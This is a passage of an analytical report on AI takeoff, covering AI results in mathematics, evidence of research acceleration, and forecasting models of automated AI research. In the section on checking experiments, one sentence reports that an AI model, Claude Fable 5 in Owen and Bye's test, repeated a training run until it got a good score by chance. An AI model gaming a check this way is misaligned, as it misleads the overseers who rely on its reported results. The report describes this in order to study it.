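4. AI will therefore advance as quickly in AI research as it did in mathematics.

AI has clearly made rapid progress in mathematics. In 2024, models could solve almost no high-school competition problems. In 2025, they reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The first open problems they solved in 2026 may have been ones that nobody had seriously tried, but mathematicians had clearly made serious attempts at Navier–Stokes.

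Famous successes, however, do not show how often AI succeeds. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* notes that it is hard to tell how common such results are among problems of significant interest. In the October release, the model made progress on about 9 per cent of the problems and fully solved about 6 per cent. Leech and colleagues note that an earlier OpenAI announcement had reported 45 per cent. The rate therefore depends heavily on which problems people choose.

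A low success rate matters less when attempts are cheap. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that each October result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing. If failed attempts cost the same, all 4,000 attempts cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,100 to $11,000 for each problem on which the model made progress.

There is also good evidence that AI excels at well-scoped problems. Its progress may have leaned less towards easily verified work, such as finding counterexamples, than Patel concedes. Only 21 per cent of the October results were counterexamples, and most of the rest were general proofs. The paper on the Riemann hypothesis describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. This fits Patel's view that AI is very persistent and unusually good at connecting ideas from neighbouring fields.

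Checking was incomplete. By 10 October, 42 per cent of the results had a full Lean proof. Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but people still have to confirm that the statement in Lean matches the original problem. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because one contained a sign error and the other two depended on it, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Another 14 needed repairs, which is normal for new mathematics. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* describes evaluating proofs in ordinary language as labour-intensive and error-prone, even for people.

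### METR's search for acceleration in other fields

If AI needed only well-scoped, checkable problems to accelerate a field, it should have accelerated other fields with such problems too. In *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?*, a METR study published in August, Cunningham and Rush (2026) checked public records of discoveries for changes in slope around January 2026. They found a sharp acceleration in computer security, some in mathematics, and no clear acceleration in optimisation (here, improving algorithms).

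| Field | Record | Earlier pace | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Vulnerabilities in cURL, a tool for transferring data | 9 in 2025 | 36 by 24 June |
| Security | Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL, an encryption library | 6 in 2025 | 39 by 5 August |
| Mathematics | Combinatorics papers posted to arXiv | 368 a month in 2025 | 743 in July |
| Mathematics | Solutions to Ben Green's 100 open problems | Just under 2 a year | 2, and half of a third, by August |
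| Optimisation | Strength of the chess program Stockfish | About 50 rating points a year | No acceleration |
| Optimisation | Exponent of matrix multiplication | Lowered by 0.0024 between 2010 and 2024 | No change by August |

Some of the acceleration is in the quantity of output more than its value. Many of the new vulnerabilities in cURL were minor. In the first half of 2026, the number of known vulnerabilities across all software grew by 45 per cent on the previous six months, but the number that attackers were known to have exploited grew by only 10 per cent. Exploitation can lag discovery by months or years, so the second figure may catch up. In mathematics, more papers need not mean more discoveries. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) compared arXiv papers from before and after the release of ChatGPT and found no rise in results per paper and no fall in errors in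 theorems.

The lack of acceleration in optimisation is a problem for Patel's argument, because optimisation is the closest of these fields to AI research. The study's data include two public competitions to train small models as fast as possible, one for a language model and one for an image classifier. Both have precise scores and tests that need fairly little compute. AI had contributed to the records in both, but its five contributions to the language-model competition accounted for only a small share of the total progress.

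Cunningham and Rush find this puzzling and suggest several explanations. People may have spent much more on searching for vulnerabilities than on improving algorithms. AI may be worse at optimisation, or the public records may be too patchy to reveal a change. Companies may also keep their best algorithms secret. Google DeepMind did announce that its AlphaEvolve system had made one important piece of code 23 per cent faster, which cut the training time of its Gemini model by 1 per cent. OpenAI reported that work by GPT-5.6 Sol had made token generation more than 15 per cent more efficient.

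If secrecy is the main explanation, AI research could be accelerating with little public evidence of it, and METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has doubled would be consistent with that. If AI is less good at optimisation, the results fit a moderate model in which the work AI does poorly slows the rest. The public evidence up to August is not enough to determine which explanation is right. In the autumn, AI broke one of the records in the study by a very large margin.

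### A rapid advance that ended at a proven limit

A matrix is a table of numbers, and training an AI model consists largely of multiplying matrices. The ordinary way to multiply two matrices that each have n rows and n columns takes about n³ operations. Researchers found methods that lowered the exponent quickly until 1990, but it has hardly fallen since.

In October 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated matrix multiplication method with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25. Outside researchers have since proved the result again. In November, the company released an AI-generated proof that no method can have a lower exponent. Decades of work had led many researchers to expect an exponent of exactly 2, according to Maier (2026) in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*.

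For matrices with a million rows, the exponents imply these numbers of operations, compared with the number at the proven limit:

| Date | Best exponent | Operations compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1969 | 3 | 32,000 times |
| 1969 | 2.8074 | 2,200 times |
| 1990 | 2.3755 | 5.7 times |
| 2024 | 2.3713 | 5.3 times |
| October 2026 | 2.25 | 1 |

The table leaves out constant factors, which can make a method with a low exponent slower than the ordinary method at any practical size. By this measure, researchers reduced the number of operations by about 6 per cent from 1990 to 2024. AI then reduced it by a factor of more than five, after which no further improvement in the exponent was possible. If the limit had been 2, as many expected, a further 32-fold reduction would have been possible.

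This result fits a moderate model in which progress is rapid and then stops. In the growth equation, the return to research, r, has dropped to zero, and more AI researchers cannot raise it. The pace of progress, whether slow or fast, is not a reliable guide to how much room for improvement is left. In 2024, someone looking at the record could reasonably have concluded that the limit was near 2.37, and would have missed the fivefold gain that remained. It would have been just as reasonable to extrapolate from October alone and expect further gains, but none were left.

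A limit on one operation does not limit AI training as a whole, because developers can also design models that need fewer or smaller multiplications, as they did with mixture-of-experts models. Nobody has proved a limit on how efficiently a computer can learn. Forethought estimates that software could improve by another 20 to 53 doublings. The 9/4 result does not show that this estimate is too high, although the estimate may still be too optimistic, as researchers' expectations for matrix multiplication were.

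The linear programming result has a similar gap between theory and practice. It bounds the number of steps in the worst case, but companies care about how long their software takes on their own problems. Gurobi, a commercial program for a related kind of planning problem, became about 1.4 times faster over its four annual releases from 2022 to 2025. The new algorithm could eventually help make such programs faster, or it could matter only to theorists.

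### Checking a proof and testing a training method

Patel's claim that AI research consists largely of well-scoped, checkable problems is the step in the argument that needs the most support. A company can check whether a new training method works, but this takes far more computing power than checking a proof.

In mathematics, a company can turn inference compute almost directly into results. The agents produced about 130 billion tokens while solving the Navier–Stokes problem. Chan and colleagues roughly equate 500,000 tokens with one researcher's working day, which would make this about 260,000 working days, or 1,000 years of work. OpenAI's systems produce that many tokens across all uses in about 20 minutes, though tokens from its strongest model cost more than most. Quanta Magazine quotes an estimate that the computing cost several million dollars.

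AI research also needs chips for experiments. Suppose AI proposed 4,000 new training methods and 9 per cent of them worked, like the 9 per cent of mathematics problems on which the model made progress. The company would have to test them all to find the ones that worked. If each test took a thousandth of the compute of a final training run, the tests would use as much compute as four final runs. If each took 1 per cent, they would use as much as 40.

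The company could save compute by testing in stages. If it tried all 4,000 methods at a ten-thousandth of the scale of a final run, and then tested the best 100 at 1 per cent, the tests would use only 1.4 times the compute of a final run. But this works only if small tests pick out the methods that help large models. It is uncertain whether they do, which also makes it hard to say how far a shortage of compute limits a takeoff.

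Experiments are also easier to misread than proofs. An AI can repeat a training run until it gets a good score by chance, as Claude Fable 5 did in Owen and Bye's test. Lean rejects invalid proofs no matter how many times the AI tries. If AI gets better at research mainly by training on tasks with reliable checks, noisy and expensive checks will slow both that learning and the research.

A survey of scientists in other fields found a similar problem with testing. *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu et al., 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain about their use of AI. They said it saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. About 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 per cent said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that when AI makes some stages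 of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later stages such as testing and checking.

Saving seven hours of a 40-hour week would let a scientist do the same work about 1.2 times as fast. These are the scientists' own estimates, and METR's trial with software developers showed that such estimates can be very wrong. Still, a moderate model with weak links predicts the growing backlog.

Whether the new bottleneck lasts depends on what causes it. More AI labour can clear a backlog of proofs that need checking or explaining, but not a backlog of experiments waiting for chips or laboratory equipment. In mathematics, AI has also taken over some of the checking, as when a model wrote the Navier–Stokes proof in Lean in 17 hours. Understanding the results may take longer. Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that he knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but has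 no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas would find some. He adds that people could also leave this work to AI.

### Proving theorems and finding good questions

In *Mathematics is Much More than Proof*, published in August, Ord raises a different objection. Computers took over numerical calculation in the twentieth century, and later much of the work of rearranging formulas, without ending mathematics. Ord expects automating proof to be another such step, after which mathematicians would still have to find questions worth answering and open up new fields.

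Finding a good question is harder than judging whether a given question is good. The mathematical statements short enough to fit on one line of a journal page outnumber the particles in the observable universe. A machine that went through them one by one, proving each true statement in a microsecond, would not reach the unit distance problem before the stars burned out. People somehow find important questions while considering only a tiny fraction of the unimportant ones. Ord sees very little evidence on whether AI can do the same. He points out that this skill has no good benchmarks, so developers also lack a reliable reward for training it.

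A question can contain most of the information in its answer. If it takes 1,000 bits to write down a theorem, the question of whether that theorem is true already contains 999 of them, and the answer supplies the last, though finding it may take decades of work. This is partly why a list of open problems is such a valuable starting point, and people compiled the lists that AI worked through in 2026.

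The same applies to results that seem to have needed little expert help. Cunningham and Rush describe earlier work at Anthropic in which a staff member who was not a mathematician asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis and left the mathematical choices to the model. They warn that expertise can still enter through choosing the problems, training the model and checking its solutions.

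Ord considers new fields even more important. For example, someone could have explained the basic ideas behind curved spaces and fractals to Euclid in an afternoon, but no one thought of them for another two thousand years. Ord thinks the returns from proving theorems in an existing field diminish fairly quickly, because mathematicians prove many of the profound and approachable ones in the first few decades, and that new fields provide more such theorems to prove.

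In terms of the growth models, AI that could only prove theorems would produce a growth spurt. It would work quickly through the problems people had set, and progress would then depend on how fast people found new ones. AI that could also open up new fields would keep raising the limit, as new architectures do in Burtsev's model, so the acceleration could last longer.

Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to ask powerful questions, and that such questions matter less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand concepts, and they care about many conjectures mainly because trying to prove them may lead to new theory. But AI companies want methods that make training more efficient or models smarter, whether or not anyone understands why they work. Something like grinding through random conjectures would therefore be far more valuable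 in AI research.

Patel's main example is the transformer. Before it appeared in 2017, many researchers had already seen that attention, its central mechanism, made training easier to run in parallel and helped models use information from longer texts. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier. If so, AI good at combining existing ideas might have found one of the field's most important advances without asking a profound question. Small experiments might even have been enough to show its value, since Gundlach and colleagues found that it had a large advantage over the older architecture in small training runs.

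But the right combination is easier to recognise afterwards. Researchers in 2015 could have combined many other ideas, and they did not pick this one. AI could compensate by trying far more combinations, but a shortage of chips would again limit how many experiments it could run. The reply also depends on the company already having a good measure of what it wants. Efficiency is easy to score, but the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' test did badly on questions where no single score defined success.

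Patel's argument is therefore strongest for improvements on known measures, such as the cost of training a model to a given level. A software-only loop also depends most on these improvements. The argument is weaker for research that first has to establish what to measure, and for methods whose value appears only in large training runs.

### Mathematics lacks the feedback loop

Even if AI research followed mathematics exactly, that would not be enough for a takeoff. A new theorem does very little to make the next AI mathematician better. Mathematics sped up because AI companies used more chips and better training methods to build stronger models. The model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem began training on 28 August 2026. By 21 September it had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems, a pace that surprised the company's mathematicians, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics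 and Artificial Intelligence*.

Mathematics in 2026 therefore shows what happens when a field suddenly receives a large amount of capable labour from outside. Both moderate and rapid models predict fast progress in that situation. They differ on whether AI's own discoveries would then supply the next increase in labour, and mathematics provides no estimate of r for that process.

The October release is also consistent with autonomous research still meeting diminishing returns. *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, a forum post, describes Tom Cunningham's idea that a company might use AI agents first, while they make cheap progress, and then turn to people for the remaining improvements. The October model made progress on about 370 problems at modest cost and failed on roughly 3,600 others. It can get further with more compute, as the 10,000 agents on Navier–Stokes showed, and a stronger model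 would presumably solve many of the remaining problems.

If AI research works the same way, each new model will bring a burst of easy improvements that then slows down. This is moderate acceleration as long as producing the next model still takes people and new chips. It becomes self-sustaining only if each model can make enough improvements to build a successor that can make even more.

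## What the full forecasting models predict

A forecast of an AI takeoff has to combine estimates of how much AI speeds up researchers, how quickly ideas get harder to find, how much compute is available, and how far software can improve. Forethought's model begins when AI takes over all the research at an AI company. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, begins with today's AI and also forecasts when full automation will arrive. Epoch AI's GATE and a simpler model by Thomas Kwa describe more gradual automation.

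| Model | What goes in | Assumption about the speed-up | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Initial speed-up, r, distance to software limits, a fixed stock of chips | r starts above 1 in about 60% of simulations | About a 60% chance of more than three years of progress in one |
| AI Futures Model (December 2025) | Coding ability, research judgment, growth in chips and staff | Better judgment alone sustains acceleration in 38% of simulations | A 26% chance of superintelligence within a year of full coding automation |
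| Kwa's model | Compute, staff, share of research that AI does | AI never does quite all of the research | AI does more than 99% of AI R&D by late 2032 |
| GATE | Compute needed for AGI, share of tasks that AI does | AI takes over more tasks as compute grows | AGI in 2034 |

AGI here means AI that can do almost everything people can, and superintelligence means AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The AI Futures Model figures use the settings of Eli Lifland, one of its authors.

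### Three years of progress in one

Forethought's simulations replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labour by 900. The first step is to estimate how much this would speed up software progress with the same stock of chips. Survey answers from five AI researchers implied a factor of about 10. When the researchers considered each source of the speed-up separately, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, their answers implied a factor of 28.

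A simple formula gives an intermediate figure of about 15. If labour and compute matter equally and λ is 0.6, having 30 times as many researchers makes progress 2.8 times faster, and having them think 30 times faster multiplies that speed by another 5.5. Forethought chose a range of 2 to 32, with a lower median of 8, partly because less capable AI would already have found some of the easy improvements.

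The median of 1.2 for the return to research, r, also depends on a series of judgments, most of them similar to those in Forethought's earlier report. The last judgment lowers the median from 1.7 to 1.2 because returns will probably get worse before AI can take over the research. Without it, far more of the simulations would accelerate.

Forethought measures the results in years of overall AI progress at the recent rate. Software contributed half of that progress, so making three years of progress in one year through software alone requires software to improve six times as fast as before, on average. The table below compares the simulations with a case in which software progress stays at its initial faster pace.

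| Progress | Forethought's simulations | Initial speed-up stays constant |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years in one year | 57% | 60% |
| At least 10 years in one year | 18% | 17% |
| At least 3 years in four months | 41% | 21% |
| At least 10 years in four months | 12% | 0% |

Over a full year, the feedback loop hardly changes the chance of making three years of progress, because simulations that accelerate roughly offset those that fade or approach the limits of software. The loop matters much more for short bursts. A one-off jump in AI labour could produce most of the three years of progress, so a 60 per cent chance of that much progress in one year does not imply a 60 per cent chance of an open-ended takeoff.

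The simulations also set the substitution parameter (ρ) to zero, which puts no ceiling on the speed-up. If ρ were −0.4, with equal weights, the ceiling would be 5.7, and three years of progress in one year would be just out of reach. Forethought calls its model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and has little confidence in the exact numbers.

### From coding and research taste to dates

The AI Futures Model divides the path to superintelligence into three stages. The first ends with an Automated Coder, an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. The second ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which a company would rather keep than all its human researchers. In the third stage, AI improves itself without needing human researchers.

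The original version estimated the date of the Automated Coder by extrapolating METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks that AI can complete. This required two difficult guesses. One was how long a task an AI must be able to complete before it can replace every programmer. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had cut this requirement from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much. The other was the shape of the trend. When Kokotajlo assumed that time horizons would grow exponentially at a steady rate rather than an accelerating one, the estimated date became five years later, 2034.

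By August 2026, the team preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) subtracts 1 from the uplift, since an uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, and assumes the remainder grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that programmers worked twice as fast with AI, that the remainder doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. On these estimates, the remainder grows from 1 to 19 in about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

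The forecast date depends heavily on the doubling time. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggest a doubling time of three and a half months, after a correction for one unusually strong model, which would bring the date forward to November 2027. Kokotajlo chose a longer doubling time, partly out of deference to other researchers.

The August update also extrapolated AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which he took as a reason to be somewhat more confident. But the same person chose the inputs for all three, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that its authors may have unconsciously favoured numbers that supported their existing views.

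The second stage depends on research taste, which is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. In the model, a top researcher gets about four times as much value from each experiment as a median researcher. AI's research taste moves through the human range as algorithms and compute improve, at a rate based on how quickly AI has passed through that range on other measures. Faster coding helps less as the company runs short of chips for experiments, so further progress depends increasingly on choosing better experiments.

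In the AI Futures Model, AI's research taste keeps improving after it takes over all the research, but ideas also keep getting harder to find. With the December 2025 settings, the growing difficulty of finding ideas slightly outweighs the improvement in taste in the median case. If taste were the only thing improving, each doubling of AI's effect on research would take 20 per cent longer than the last. By this test, the model is less favourable to a software-only loop than Forethought's. But it also includes growth in the stock of chips, so some simulations reach superintelligence quickly even though software alone would not have sustained the acceleration.

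### Five years later, then sooner again

The December 2025 model forecast much later dates than the model behind *AI 2027*. With median settings, the date for a milestone close to the Automated Coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those five years came from a smaller effect of AI on research before full automation. In the old model, AI that doubled research effort kept software progress at twice its old rate forever, even though new ideas get harder to find. Slower growth in compute and staff, the need for compute to run experiments, and new estimates of other parameters each added about a year.

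New evidence then brought the forecasts forward. These are the two authors' median dates for an Automated Coder:

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Faster growth in time horizons explains much of the change in April. In August, the two authors' forecasts still differed by more than two years, even though they used the same model. The forecasts since August assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible, so someone who expects governments or companies to slow it down could accept the model and still give a later date.

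### More gradual models

GATE bases the training compute needed for AGI on estimates for the human brain. It divides software and hardware research into many tasks, which AI gradually takes over as compute and algorithms improve. According to AI Futures Project, GATE's median settings give AGI in 2034. An earlier model by Tom Davidson used the same method and originally gave 2040, but with newer data it gives the late 2020s or early 2030s. A later date in such a model may therefore reflect old figures for compute and algorithms as much as a different view of the feedback loop. GATE also does not claim to describe progress after full automation well, so its AGI date is weak evidence about whether a takeoff would follow.

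Kwa's model, from early 2026, is a deliberately simplified version of the AI Futures Model. It leaves out research taste and rules out full automation of research, though AI comes ever closer to it. The work AI can't do therefore limits the speed-up, as Amdahl's law describes. Even so, in the median case AI does more than 99 per cent of AI R&D by late 2032. If AI did that share instantly, research labour would increase at least 100-fold, though a shortage of chips could still hold back progress.

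### The forecast that METR's assessment overturned

In August 2026, Kokotajlo's version of the AI Futures Model, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4 per cent chance that AI would be speeding up overall progress at least 1.7-fold by November. METR's assessment of Anthropic implied a speed-up of about that size. Five days after that assessment came out, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published new forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of them now think a SAR will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development substantially, whereas in August even Kokotajlo gave only a 50 per cent chance of one before 2029. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

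Lifland and colleagues used several methods to estimate when a SAR will arrive:

| Method | Date for a SAR |
|---|---|
| Extrapolate the recent trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolate the labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extrapolate the share of Anthropic's work at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extrapolate how much each point of the capabilities index adds to research speed | July or December 2027 |
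| Use a simple model by Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only simulations that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

Most of the methods give 2027, but they rely on much of the same evidence. Several depend on METR's assessment, and others use Anthropic's polls of its staff or Claude's own ratings of how much work it does. The date from Davidson's model assumes that a software-only loop sustains itself, which sceptics dispute.

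The last method, which keeps the existing model and discards every simulation that does not match METR's result, gives the earliest date. In the typical surviving simulation, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. The method's weakness is that it treats an unlikely result as a sign that an unlikely simulation was right, when the measurement could be wrong instead. Suppose there was a 4 per cent chance of a true speed-up this large, and that METR would report one by mistake in a tenth of the other cases. Out of 100 cases, METR would report a large speed-up correctly in 4 and mistakenly in about 10. The one-in-ten error rate is only an illustration, but the example shows that a surprising measurement has to be very reliable to justify such a large change in the forecast.

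The model could also be wrong, in which case the few simulations that happen to match may be a poor guide to what comes next. Lifland and colleagues looked for errors in the model that could explain the surprise, but they call this work highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusions. They published quickly because they considered the subject urgent, and they warn that their modelling may contain mistakes, though they doubt any would change the main conclusions.

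How fast the speed-up is growing is even less certain than its current size. Lifland and colleagues also kept only simulations with a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026 and a 1.7-fold speed-up in November, which moved the dates later. On these figures, AI's addition to the pace of progress grew from 20% of the normal pace to 70% in six months. If it grew by the same factor again, progress would be about 3.5 times as fast as normal by May 2027. But METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up of only 1.3-fold. If AI accounted for a 1.3-fold speed-up in November, the same method would give a speed-up of only 1.45-fold in May 2027.

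Other comparisons with *AI 2027* also disagree. On the new figures, AI's speed-up of research is five months ahead of the scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, had found that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to 75. Naam found a much larger gap for task length. The tasks AI should be able to complete according to *AI 2027* are more than 110 times as long as those OpenAI and Google measured in their own work. Because these comparisons differ so much, it is risky to base a forecast on a single measure of acceleration.

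### A smaller role for AI labour

The economist Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings but later doubted what forecasters were inferring from them. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as the main cause of the acceleration, but not faster growth in experiment compute, as Tadepalli (2026) points out in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*. According to a model by Ryan Greenblatt, doubling experiment compute relative to the earlier trend makes overall progress 1.24 times faster. If Anthropic's progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, such a doubling would leave a factor of about 1.5 to be explained by other causes.

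Tadepalli thinks such an increase is very likely, because a company whose researchers have become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. AI would still be an indirect cause of the faster progress, but this kind of speed-up is harder to repeat, since the company has to keep buying chips or take them from other uses.

Tadepalli also questions the large productivity gains that Anthropic's staff report. In the model, making every researcher seven times faster is worth about as much as having 49 times as many researchers, so a company with such a gain should rather lose 98 per cent of its researchers than lose its AI. When OpenAI asked its researchers about a similar trade, the median researcher said they would give up 40 per cent of the team's staff, or 30 per cent of its compute, to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates from this that AI makes researchers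 only about 1.3 times faster and overall progress about 1.1 times faster.

That comparison understates AI's total effect, because GPT-5.2 was already useful, and the answers come from OpenAI's staff instead of Anthropic's. Tadepalli therefore expects the true effect to be somewhat larger. Still, asking people what they would give up to keep AI is probably more reliable than asking how many times faster they feel, since it makes them consider their whole job.

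Tadepalli notes that Google DeepMind's latest models compete with those of Anthropic and OpenAI, although its reported research automation looks more like OpenAI's than like the acceleration METR found at Anthropic. This is another reason to doubt that better internal AI already determines which company leads. If it did, Google DeepMind should have found it hard to catch up. The evidence is limited because public models do not show how far ahead the companies' internal models are.

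### Forecasts from people

People who have seen the same evidence give very different dates. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that timelines should be shorter but puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent. The same post reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months and wants developers to pause. Patel expects superintelligence by 2030.

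Ege Erdil, an economist of AI, expects a longer wait. In a debate that Patel published in late November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI better than any human expert. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. These views are compatible with rapid AI progress in the next few years.

A Forecasting Research Institute panel gave even later dates. Its members forecast when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens by 2100. The median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with outstanding records of prediction. The panel answered in April and May 2026, before most of the year's famous results in mathematics and before METR's assessment.

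These forecasts differ partly because they address different questions. Replacing AI researchers is a narrower task than outperforming professionals in every office job. Wording can matter even when questions seem similar. AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey in which academics gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for full automation of all occupations.

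### The assumptions behind the disagreement

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers from companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but 16 of the interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles.

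Each group has reasons to favor its own view. Several interviewees said academics risk their reputations by discussing an intelligence explosion, while companies attract believers and benefit from investors' excitement. The sample was also far from random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and many of those who agreed had published on the subject or came through personal recommendations. The interviews took place before most of the 2026 evidence appeared, so they are more useful for the reasons people gave than for how many held each view.

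Compute was the constraint mentioned most often, in 11 interviews. Assumptions about compute are also among those that most affect the models, since Forethought's results depend on the speed-up not having a low ceiling.

Fifteen researchers distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected the first to be harder for AI. Two thought the main difficulty was recognising which ideas are good. In the AI Futures Model, this corresponds to how quickly research taste improves relative to how quickly ideas get harder to find. Suppose the first doubling of AI's effect on research takes six months. If each later doubling takes 20 per cent longer than the one before, as in the model's median case for taste alone, ten doublings take 13 years. If each takes 30 per cent less time, as in the older *AI 2027* model, ten doublings take 19 months.

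Forecasters also disagree about whether skill at AI research leads quickly to skill at everything else. In the AI Futures Model, a single measure of progress determines when a SAR arrives and when AI matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and the second milestone soon follows the first. Five of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed named data as a possible limit, and Tadepalli notes that people with long timelines often expect a shortage of data outside AI research to delay the spread of AI's skills to other work. METR's assessment of Anthropic provides no evidence on this question, because it measured progress on well-specified tasks. Someone could therefore accept that AI will take over AI research in 2027 and still expect it to need many more years to master the rest of human work.

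## What evidence would count against each kind of model

Moderate and rapid models both fit most of what researchers have measured so far, including some of the most widely quoted figures. Telling them apart requires observations that the two kinds of model predict differently.

### Evidence that fits both kinds of model

A doubled pace of progress, like the one METR estimated for Anthropic, could be a step towards a ceiling or the start of a runaway process. If t is the time in years, the pace in the first case might be 1 + 2 ÷ (1 + 5^(2−t)), an S-shaped curve that levels off at three times normal. In the second, it might be 4 ÷ (4 − t), which becomes infinite after four years.

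| Years | Pace if it levels off | Pace if it runs away |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2.5 | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| 3.5 | 2.8 | 8.0 |
| 4 | 2.9 | Infinite |

The curves differ by less than 0.1 for the first two years. A capabilities index would not separate them quickly either. If the normal pace is 15 points a year, the runaway process gains less than one extra point in the six months after the pace doubles. That is smaller than the uncertainty in a single model's score, since Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval for OpenAI's o3 spans about three points. The gap grows by another five points in the following six months, which would be easy to detect, but by then the runaway process would be only a year from reaching infinity.

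A steep benchmark curve is no better as a test. The highest score on Epoch AI's index has risen linearly, by 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. A new training method can therefore more than double the rate of progress without any further acceleration.

The slope also becomes hard to measure when models solve nearly all the tasks in a test. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes two models released two and a half months apart. Claude Opus 4.5 could complete software tasks about five hours long half of the time, and the estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours. But the 95 per cent interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the true gain could have been anywhere from almost nothing to thirteenfold.

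The share of code written by AI is even weaker evidence. Chan and colleagues report that at Anthropic it rose from low single digits to over 80 per cent between January 2025 and May 2026. Both kinds of model allow the share to approach 100 per cent, and any improvement after that would not show up in it.

### Five predictions that could fail

| Observation | Moderate models | Rapid models |
|---|---|---|
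| Software progress once growth in compute slows | Each doubling of efficiency takes longer than the last | Doublings take less and less time once AI does nearly all the research |
| Research productivity gained per ECI point | Stays below the threshold, or exceeds it only briefly | Rises above the threshold and stays there |
| Effect of labour uplift on the pace of progress | Each further doubling of uplift adds less | Further doublings keep adding about as much |
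| Time between model generations | Falls, then settles at a minimum | Keeps falling |
| Work that is hard to check | AI improves much more slowly than on checkable tasks | AI soon improves at this work too |

When growth in training compute slows, overall progress slows at once in both kinds of model, because compute contributes to it directly. The useful evidence is therefore how algorithmic efficiency behaves afterwards. Chan and colleagues calculate a rapid case in which AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. They average Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three areas of AI research, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. With these values, each doubling of efficiency takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, the pace rises tenfold within about 17 months.

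On Chan and colleagues' numbers, the second and third doublings of efficiency would take 3.4 and 2.6 months. If each doubling took 15 per cent longer than the last, they would take 5.2 and 5.9 months. A reliable measure of efficiency could therefore distinguish these two cases within about a year of full automation. Slower doublings would be stronger evidence against Chan and colleagues' numbers than against rapid models in general, because those numbers leave out shortages of compute and data.

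Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each ECI point raises research productivity by 9 per cent, against a threshold of about 15 per cent. At 14 points a year, a gain of 9 per cent a point would make research 3.5 times as productive after one year, while 15 per cent would make it about eight times as productive. Today's surveys are too imprecise to distinguish the two rates, since the answers from Anthropic's staff and METR's respondents differed by about as much. It would count against rapid models if the gain stayed near 9 per cent while AI took over most of the remaining research, and against moderate models if the gain stayed above the threshold for several generations.

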